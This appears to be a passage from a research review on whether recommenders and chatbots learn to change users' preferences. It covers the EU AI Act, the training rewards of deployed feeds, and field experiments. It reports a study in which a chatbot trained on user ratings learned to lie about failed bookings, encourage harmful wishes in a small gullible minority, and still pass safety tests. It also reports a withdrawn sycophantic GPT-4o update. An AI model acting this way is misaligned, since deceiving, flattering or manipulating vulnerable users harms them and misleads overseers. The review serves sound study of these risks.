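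This makes the criterion easier to apply than one based on incentives, because nobody has to estimate how users would otherwise have developed. But it covers nearly every feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks, so it can't distinguish feeds that gain by changing their users from those that don't. The criterion may work better for the maths tutor. A tutor that picks exercises to help students understand is showing them reasons, while one that teaches tricks for passing tests may not be.

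### Incentives and the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" but doesn't define them. When the European Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed a definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, based on an early version of Carroll, Chan and colleagues' work. They suggested that regulators look for cases where training rewards an outcome, the system counts as aiming for it under Ashton's test, and people are largely unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Their definition left out harm, but the draft law separately required significant harm. They also warned against relying too heavily on covertness, since a guilt trip can work on someone who recognises it.

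Franklin and colleagues wanted the ban to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could distort what someone wants now and affect what they do only much later, when the link would be hard to see. The final wording, quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, still refers to techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people.

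The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on interpreting it two days later. The guidelines are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines describe purposefully manipulative techniques as those that exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence. Like the definitions for language models, this description concerns the method of influence, not what training rewards.

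Commentators disagree about whether the ban requires intent. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that it covers only intentional manipulation and so misses answers that are accurate but misleading. But DLA Piper (2025), summarising the draft guidelines, reports that the ban doesn't require a human intent to deceive, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads the guidelines similarly. The words "or the effect" in the ban support this reading, although that reading leaves unclear what "purposefully" adds.

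Other areas of law have the same difficulty. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that manipulating a financial market is illegal in the United States only if it is intentional, while the United Kingdom doesn't require intent. Most American law on deceptive trading doesn't require intent either, but courts treat proof of it as important evidence.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) objects that Article 5(1)(a) attributes purposes to software by describing a system that "deploys" techniques, as a strategic actor would. A test based on incentives could define "purposefully" without requiring that a company meant to manipulate people or that the software has purposes of its own.

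Such a test could also help apply an exception in the guidelines, which exempts incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. If a feed gives up clicks early on to change its users and earns more from them later, its owner would struggle to call the change incidental. But showing that the feed had no incentive to change its users wouldn't be a complete defence, since the ban also covers effects that nobody aimed for. No regulator appears to have used a test of this kind.

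Even a clear incentive would not be enough for the ban to apply. The technique must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that the Act will prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly minor conversations with a chatbot, although the Act covers such harm in principle. A feed that gradually shifts a user's preferences from news to outrage raises the same difficulty. No single click on an outrage post is likely to cause significant harm, so a regulator would have to link a larger harm, such as damage to the user's mental health, to the whole sequence of posts.

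## What deployed recommenders and chatbots are trained to optimise

A regulator applying a test based on incentives would need to know how companies train their systems. In the simulations, a recommender gains by changing its users only if its reward depends on what they do later, its horizon is long enough for the change to increase its reward, and it has enough data to discover that increase. Companies have published enough about some of their systems for a rough check of these conditions.

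### Reinforcement learning at YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou

Two of the early examples come from YouTube. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a system that proposes candidate videos, and Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, trained one that ranks them. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a system that decides whether Facebook should send someone a push notification. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, built a video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou.

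| System | Reward | Horizon | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidates (Chen and colleagues) | User activity, with zero for videos the user doesn't click | 4 to 10 hours | Viewing time up 0.85% |
| YouTube ranking (Ie and colleagues) | Engagement | A fixed number of days, not published | Significant rise in engagement, shown only in a chart |
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Activity and interactions on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification | Not stated | "Significant improvement", with no figure |
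| Short videos (Cai and colleagues) | Viewing time | One session, with a discount factor of 0.95 | Viewing time up 0.336% |

Not all of these gains measure the value of looking ahead. Chen and colleagues used the same reward in both versions they compared. Their system learns from records of videos that older systems chose, so it has to correct for those choices. The 0.85% gain came from adapting this correction to a page of several videos. Their system was also only one of many that proposed candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked.

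Ie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a longer planning horizon. For three weeks they compared a ranker that planned for later engagement with YouTube's existing one, which scored videos by expected immediate engagement. Both had the same inputs and network design, and the long-horizon ranker led to sessions with more engagement. This suggests that planning for later engagement helped, but not that it helped by changing users' tastes. They suggest that a system can also gain in the long run by learning what a user likes or by leaving the user more satisfied. In their simulations, the long-horizon systems recommended items of higher average quality than the system that considered only immediate engagement.

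Cai and colleagues used a discount factor that makes a minute of viewing 14 videos later count about half as much as a minute now. A session ends when the user leaves the app, so the system gets no reward for bringing the user back tomorrow. The 0.336% is measured against an ordinary supervised ranker, which differed in both its learning method and its horizon. Another version in the same test optimised only immediate shares, downloads and comments, and it raised viewing time by 0.117% without planning ahead.

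Facebook's notification system mostly affects when people open Facebook, so it seems more likely to change their habits than their tastes. Its engineers also kept the proportion of notifications it sent close to the previous system's.

Gauci and colleagues built a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning. It looks for a feature of the situation that the system's actions affect and that predicts the reward. If no such feature exists, the problem is a bandit problem. The test resembles Everitt and colleagues' check for instrumental control incentives. Facebook's engineers wanted to find such a feature, because without one there was nothing to plan for. But the feature could be as harmless as the number of notifications a person has recently received.

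### Learning from an older system's choices

Large platforms have plenty of data; the Facebook system retrained daily on batches of tens of millions of steps. But companies can't freely test long sequences of recommendations on real people, so their systems learn mostly from records of what earlier versions showed.

How a system estimates the long-term effects of its recommendations affects which strategies it can find. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) describes a recommender that estimates how much a user will listen in future if it recommends a given item now and the existing system makes every other recommendation. The YouTube ranker likewise estimated values under the policy that had produced its data. Chen and colleagues used an approximation that ignores how a new policy would change the situations users later reach.

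In the earlier example of news and outrage, replacing one news report with an outrage post loses a tenth of a click on that post but adds 0.1 to the chance of a click on each of the next four outrage posts. If the existing feed would show only news afterwards, the replacement reduces total clicks. A system that evaluates one change at a time will therefore reject it and never reach the outrage-only feed, which would get more clicks. If the existing feed would show at least two more outrage posts, the replacement increases total clicks.

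Repeated retraining can therefore find strategies that a single round would miss. A recommender that already shows some outrage learns to show a little more, and its successor then learns from a feed where an extra outrage post is worth more. Ie and colleagues describe their periodic retraining as such a process, with each round evaluating the current policy and then improving it. The audio recommender's designers updated their policy this way only once, but they note that repeating the update would in theory lead to the best possible policy.

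### Objectives in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have since adopted generative recommenders. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes the one at Kuaishou, which represents each video by a short code and predicts the codes of videos to show, much as a language model predicts words. A single model replaces the usual chain of filters and rankers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it to earn higher scores from a reward system. The OneRec team says reinforcement learning had limited effect in the older designs. OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version, and raised the time people spent by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in the Lite version.

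More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean longer horizons. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping recommender at Kuaishou whose reward comes from the company's ranking model. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao and updates itself every day using rewards based on click rates. A system is still myopic if its reward covers only the response to what is on the screen, whatever algorithm it uses. A higher predicted score may not even increase immediate engagement. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a live test in which one training method improved some reward-model scores but did not significantly change the main measures of real engagement.

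Longer-term goals appear more clearly in the live tests companies use to judge new systems. *PIT* (2026) names time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of retention as the main indicators at Kuaishou. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test on the company's Brazilian app that used usage time per device as the core measure and also counted how many users came back after one, three and seven days. For Kuaishou's push notifications, *HGenPush* (2026) reports a 0.181% rise in daily active users. Shopping services also measure sales. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that a new recommender on the Chinese marketplace 1688 raised the value of sales by 3.4% over the previous generative recommender.

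Pinterest has moved retention closer to the training itself. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. People who saved images and followed chains of related ones were more likely to be in this group. Those who browsed lightly across many topics were less likely to be, after the researchers adjusted for how much each person had seen.

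Pinterest then used such behaviour as a reward. One version of the reward adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow a recommendation within the same session, giving less weight to later ones. Another penalises recommendations that people open and abandon almost immediately. Pinterest now uses this approach in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. Wang and colleagues report gains in engagement and retention.

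Most of these recent accounts come from Kuaishou, so they are a limited guide to the rest of the industry. The companies described usually train their systems on responses that arrive immediately or within a session, and judge the results by time spent, sales or whether people return. X's published feed code also ranks posts by predicted engagement. The condition that rewards depend on later behaviour therefore holds for some systems' training and for many companies' testing.

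### Selection through retraining and testing

A company might therefore end up with a recommender that changes its users even if it never trains one to plan ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulative strategies that raise profits, even when each model optimises only short-term measures. The argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers build a new version of a recommender and train it on immediate responses.
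2. They give it to a random group of users, keep the old version for another group, and compare how much time people spend or how many return.
3. If the new version happens to change its users so that they come back more, this counts in its favour.
4. The company launches the winner, and the records it produces help to train later versions.

This is the same kind of outer loop that revealed a hidden incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests of population-based training. Live tests also commonly assign each user to one version for the whole test, so a version benefits from any changes it has caused in its users, which context swapping was meant to prevent.

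Testing can also lead developers to give a model a longer horizon. Cai and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.95 because it worked best for viewing time in live experiments. For shares, downloads and comments, zero worked best.

The tests are precise enough for small effects to be rewarded. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a test on Kuaishou with about 20 million users in each group. Usage time per user rose by 0.12%, with a margin of error of about 0.06 percentage points. *SWIM* (2026) reports that people spend more than two hours a day in the app, so the increase is about nine seconds a day. A test of this size could therefore detect a small gain despite the random noise that Freitas-Groff expected to hide it.

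It could also detect an effect confined to a few people. If a new version raised usage by 10% among 2% of users and didn't affect anyone else, average usage would rise by about 0.2%, which is more than the gain in the *PROMISE* test.

There are reasons to expect this selection to be weak, however. Many of these tests last only a week, and even the longer Taobao test lasted only thirty days, so benefits that take months to appear would not affect the result. Companies also typically compare a few versions at a time, whereas population-based training needed a large population to produce the effect reliably. Engineers also usually have a reason for each change they test, while population-based training makes random changes.

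There is good evidence that such loops exist, but nobody has shown that they select for influence. In Facebook's test, the new notification system at first performed about as well as the old one, then did better as it retrained daily on data from its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to better learning, since a system often misjudges actions that rarely appear in its data. But the results would look the same if people had gradually changed in response to the notifications.

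The Pinterest study is similarly ambiguous. Wang and colleagues chose rewards for their association with occasional users becoming regular ones, but they note that parts of their analysis are observational. People who have just started planning a wedding, for instance, might save more images and visit more often without Pinterest having changed what they want.

A company could check the argument by comparing the versions it launched with those it rejected. If the launched versions had shifted users' tastes more than rejected versions that served existing tastes equally well, this would suggest that testing selects for influence. No company appears to have published such a comparison.

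### Chatbots that learn from users' ratings

Chatbot companies face a similar choice of reward. They can train a model on ratings from paid annotators or on feedback from its users, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. User feedback is free and plentiful, but training on it rewards the model for pleasing the particular person it is talking to.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns from user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and its replies were rated on those users' behalf by other language models. The researchers then trained it towards highly rated conversations and away from badly rated ones. They did this in four settings, using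 about 128,000 different conversation openings. Each conversation had only one or two exchanges.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Apparent success, since the user can't see that the booking tool failed | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from making one |
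| Advice | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth, so they made most therapy users respond well to good advice. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful wishes and behaved properly with almost everyone else. In the main version, the descriptions hinted that the exploitable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

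The remedies they tried worked only partly:

- **Adding safety training.** Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when these made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.
- **Filtering out bad conversations.** A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

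Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of therapy users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same on these tests as the original model.

The experiment used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour, so it can't show how common such users are in reality. The finding about small minorities is more useful because it applies even if only a few people give this kind of feedback. It also matters for recommenders, which personalise what they show and could affect a vulnerable minority without changing the average across users much.

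### Winning approval and changing preferences

A chatbot can earn a good rating without changing what the user wants. In the therapy setting, users arrive with a harmful wish and the conversation ends after one reply, so the chatbot gains by endorsing a preference they already have. The political setting works the same way. Both are like a feed that shows outrage to someone who already likes it.

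The advice setting is closer to the problem with recommenders. In one example, users start out unsure whether to smoke. The chatbot gets better ratings later in the conversation if they try smoking and enjoy it, so it gains by influencing their decision first. Talking someone out of a trip after a failed booking also changes what they want to do, while lying about the booking changes only what they believe.

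Longer conversations should give a chatbot more chance to gain by changing its users, as the horizon theorem of Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggests for simple cases. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps but saw no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence about what a better learning method would do.

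In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said on 2 May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

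OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Users in A/B tests seemed to like it, and the company's pre-launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The episode shows that live testing can favour a harmful change when it measures what users like. It is weaker evidence about changing preferences, since people who already enjoy praise will reward it without any change in what they want.

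## What experiments on live platforms have measured

Companies' own tests mostly record what people do in an app, such as how long they stay. Academic researchers have combined randomised experiments with surveys, browser extensions and automated accounts to find out whether a feed also changes what people want or believe. Most of these experiments changed what people saw and did, and a few changed their opinions. None tested whether a recommender had learned to change its users because doing so raised its reward.

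### What a change in clicks can mean

A rise in clicks may mean that the recommender has learned more about its users, that better items have become available, or that users' preferences have changed. Records of what appeared in people's feeds help to separate supply from response. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a field experiment on a Chinese short-video platform, splits viewing into two parts:

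videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play.

Users in the control group received an average of 17.5 gaming videos a day and played 6.5 of them, or 37%. During the experiment, users in the treatment group received 7.3% more gaming videos and played 10.0% more, so they played about 38% of those they received. Most of the extra viewing therefore came from receiving more gaming videos. The small rise in the share played could reflect a stronger taste for games or a better selection of gaming videos.

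The share of posts seen that users engage with can also mislead. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment in which participants saw fewer posts from sources that shared their politics. Their total engagement with such posts fell, but they engaged at a higher rate with the ones they still saw. A researcher who looked only at the rate might conclude that participants had come to like these posts more, when the experiment had only made the posts scarcer.

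Neither measure shows which desires people endorse. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning this requires other sources of information, including introspection and discussion.

Even a lasting change in someone's choices may come from discovering a preference they already had. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. In a platform's records, such a realisation could look the same as a change in preferences that the recommender had caused.

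### Ratings in the laboratory

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a recommender's predicted rating of an item before asking for their own. They kept the item the same but made some of the predictions artificially high or low. People who saw higher predictions gave higher ratings.

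Such an effect would inflate the score of a system judged on accuracy. Suppose a viewer would give a programme three stars, but gives it three and a half after seeing the system's prediction of four. The system's error falls from one star to half a star, although its prediction is no better. But the researchers chose the false predictions, so no system had learned to exploit the effect. A rating that someone gives moments after seeing a number may also be a poor measure of their lasting tastes.

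### Automated accounts that copy real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined two kinds of study that YouTube researchers had long relied on. Panel studies recorded what people watched over many months, but not what YouTube recommended to them or what they would have watched without its recommendations. Audits used automated accounts that followed the recommendations by a fixed rule, but had no matching real viewer for comparison.

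They took 125 viewing histories, each 120 videos long, from a panel of US desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 93 came from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right and 32 from people who watched centrist news. For each history, four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube would treat them as the same kind of viewer. One account then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a different rule, choosing the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar's top 30, or a random one from the homepage's top 15.

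On average, the accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the account that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history had been 30 or 120 videos long. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history.

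Hosseinmardi and colleagues also estimated the gap by regression, at 0.016 to 0.047 points of their partisanship score, depending on the rule. These estimates are intercepts, so they give the gap for someone who had watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first half, not the average gap. The comparison between groups of viewers is better evidence.

The results are evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations in this period kept pushing far-right viewers further right, but they don't show where those viewers' tastes came from. The paper treats the gap between the real person's viewing and the recommended videos as the person's own preference. If YouTube had given someone a taste for far-right videos years earlier, this method would still count it as the person's own. Automated accounts have no tastes, so the experiment also couldn't measure whether recommendations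 change a viewer's tastes.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured effects on people using a site they built to resemble YouTube, with YouTube's real videos and recommendations. In three experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get either balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue, or slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposite side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average.

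Slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. If people had picked at random from the lists, the share would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in the lists alone could explain the change in viewing.

Attitudes hardly changed. The researchers scored views on each issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and each experiment could reliably detect an average shift of between 0.02 and 0.04. Most estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from the third experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right.

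A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, in which a feed serves ever more extreme content. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme. The increasing sequences had no more effect on participants' views than the constant ones. Moderates' views depended somewhat on whether the videos were liberal or conservative, which suggests that the method could have detected a sizeable effect of increasing extremity.

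The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, but even samples of this size could miss a strong effect on a few people. If slanted lists moved 2% of viewers by 0.5 and left everyone else unchanged, the average would shift by only 0.01. Small effects could also add up. If each session moved a viewer by 0.002 and the change lasted, 50 sessions would move them by 0.1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, susceptible group.

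The experiments also contained no learning system. The researchers wrote the rule that slanted the lists, and the lists didn't adapt to anything a viewer had done before the last video. The experiments therefore measured how slanted recommendations affect people, but didn't test which recommendations a system would choose if it gained from changing people's preferences.

### Engagement ranking and what users say they want

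Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied the ranking algorithm that Twitter had built to increase engagement. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, and the layout did not show which set each post came from.

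The researchers reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically vary. The algorithm's posts expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents (0.17 SD).

Participants also said, for each post, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 SD, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 SD. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so engagement was a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) investigated the same kind of gap by comparing the values expressed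 in the feeds of 715 US users with the values those users said they held.

Ranking by what people say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's posts by stated preference, anger and hostility fell. Hostility fell mainly because the new selection had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

The study measured reactions to single posts at one point in time. It shows that the algorithm selected posts that made people feel more hostile in the moment, but not that this hostility lasted or that the algorithm gained from it. A myopic feed would select the same posts if angry content attracted more immediate engagement.

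### Switching a feed off and on

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for weeks (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Surveys over the following three months found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

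A chronological feed removed some kinds of content that critics worry about and added others. These changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out, so a null result for the whole switch doesn't mean that none of them had an effect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching from X's chronological feed to its algorithmic one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one.

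Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on had these effects:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 77% | 82% |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 20% | 25% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33% | 41% |
| Followed at least one conservative account | 8% | 12% |

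The algorithm moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the two parties. The political effects seem to have occurred among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. People who left the algorithmic feed moved an estimated 0.02 SD in a conservative direction, whereas a full reversal would have moved them about 0.12 SD in a liberal direction. This group was large enough to rule out a full reversal.

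Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, and some users began to follow conservative activists. Posts from these accounts would also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had kept the chronological setting. People who had used the algorithm for years and then switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it.

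The asymmetry may have another explanation, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves. Someone who rejects the default feed may react to an algorithm differently from someone who accepts it. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, race and education, but they could not adjust for personality.

The experiment gives good evidence that a deployed recommender changed its users' opinions, but it doesn't show why X's algorithm promoted conservative posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so the system may have selected content that drew engagement. The company's owner may also have preferred such posts. People used X more and became more conservative, but the experiment can't show that their new opinions caused any of the extra use.

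*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* calculated what TikTok would recommend if it relied only on observable engagement, such as plays, likes, comments and shares, and compared this with the partisan balance of what automated accounts received. A similar comparison on X could show whether public engagement explains the conservative tilt. But public counts differ from the reward a company uses in training, and the method doesn't measure changes in people.

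### Why some studies find effects and others don't

The experiments on Meta's platforms and the one on X both found that switching the algorithm off had little political effect within weeks or months. Their results on partisanship and hostility between parties also agree. On X, neither changed when the algorithm was switched on or off. Adults tend to keep their party loyalties for a long time. Their views on a recent criminal investigation or a foreign war, where the X experiment did find effects, may be less settled.

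The studies also differ in timing. Milli and colleagues asked people immediately after each post how they felt, while Guess and colleagues surveyed participants weeks later about politics in general. A post can make someone angrier at the other party for an hour without having any effect that a later survey would detect.

Hostility between parties can change, however. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds. Gauthier and colleagues report that this changed how people felt about the parties. The intervention targeted one kind of post, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. By those measures, X would have lost little by showing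 less hostility, so it may have had little incentive to promote such posts.

Because users keep following accounts they added while the algorithm was on, a chronological feed doesn't show what they would have seen if the algorithm had never existed. Studies that compare chronological and algorithmic feeds will therefore miss any influence the algorithm has already had on whom people follow. This may explain why leaving Facebook reduced polarisation in 2018, while switching off its algorithm in 2020 did not. People who left also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed.

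### A campaign that kept people awake

Most of these experiments changed what a feed showed and then measured the effects on people, but the experiment on the Chinese platform also tracked what the recommender did next. For a week in the spring of 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one. The researchers analysed 100,000 of these users and 100,000 others.

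Only 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Even so, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

The researchers think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had collected few responses that could have corrected the mistake. The campaign supplied those responses, and the recommender used them to update its estimates of what these users liked. The treatment group's feeds support this explanation, because they shifted most towards categories that celebrity fans already watched. Viewing of live streams, which a separate system handles, didn't change.

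The videos recommended in the eight weeks after the campaign fit this account poorly. The share of celebrity videos in the treatment group's feeds was only 0.6% higher than in the control group's, while the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher. If people watch more gaming videos late at night, a group that stayed up later would receive more of them for that reason alone. The estimated effect is also remarkably large for one short video. If the reminders caused the whole difference, receiving one nearly doubled a person's late-night use that week.

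The lasting effect could have come from changed users, a changed recommender or both. The researchers could have separated these causes by freezing the recommender for half of the treatment group, since any effect that lasted under the frozen version would have come from the users. If the researchers' explanation is right, users' tastes stayed the same, but the recommender turned a brief, accidental change in what they saw into a lasting change in their habits. Repeated retraining could preserve an accidental preference shift in the same way.

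### Which claims the experiments test

The worry about recommenders combines three claims: users changed, the recommender caused the change, and it did so because the change raised its reward. The table covers the first two.

| Study | Did users change? | Did a recommender cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adomavicius and colleagues | Yes, in the ratings they reported | Displayed predictions did, but researchers had altered them |
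| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Not tested | Tested only for the videos that accounts received |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes in viewing, hardly in attitudes | Researchers' slanted lists changed the viewing |
| Milli and colleagues | Yes, in feelings just after reading | Twitter's selection of posts did |
| Guess and colleagues | Yes in use, not detectably in attitudes | Switching the algorithm off reduced use |
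| Piccardi and colleagues | Yes, in feelings about the parties | Researchers' reordering of X's feed did |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Yes, in some opinions and in whom they followed | Switching X's algorithm on did |
| *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* | Yes in use; tastes not measured directly | A boost did at first, and later updates probably prolonged it |

No study in the table tests the third claim. Testing it would require changing what the system gains from influencing people, whereas these studies changed the feed, the order of posts or the numbers on the screen. They also didn't measure whether people became easier to predict, which is central to Russell's argument.

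### A test of the incentive

A platform could test all three claims in one experiment:

1. Engineers train two recommenders on the same records and with the same network design. One maximises the immediate response, and the other maximises responses over several weeks.
2. The platform assigns users to them at random, and gives a third group a fixed reference feed.
3. A small part of every feed, such as one post in 200, comes at random from a pool that is the same for all groups. Because the groups receive the same mix of these posts, differences in how they respond reflect differences in the users. Surveys ask whether people endorse any change.
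4. After some weeks, the platform moves a random part of each group to the reference feed. If people from the long-horizon group then click more than the others do, the change in them has made them more valuable to the platform.
5. Engineers retrain the long-horizon recommender with the same horizon but no credit for clicks that result from changed preferences. If it no longer chooses the sequences that changed people, this is evidence that the reward explains why it had learned them.

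The last step is necessary because a longer horizon has other effects, such as discouraging clickbait. The engineers could use a path-specific objective to compute the new score, and they would need to compare several training runs of each kind.

If the experiment were run on the invented feed of news and outrage, users' chance of clicking on a randomly chosen outrage post would stay at 0.4 in the myopic group and rise to 0.8 in the long-horizon group. If the long-horizon feed were then retrained without credit for changed tastes, it would show news.

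Real effects would probably be much smaller. To detect a rise from 10% to 10.1% in the click rate on the shared posts, by the usual statistical standards, each group would need about 1.4 million views of those posts. The Chinese platform has over 400 million daily users and could collect that many views within a day. If the participants in the X experiment had formed two such groups, each person would have had to see more than 500 of the shared posts. The true number would probably be higher, because one person's responses tend to be similar.

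Researchers could use the same shared posts to test Russell's version of the claim. They would train one click predictor before the experiment, leave it unchanged, and compare its errors across the groups at the end. If the long-horizon recommender had made its users more predictable, the errors would be smallest for its group.

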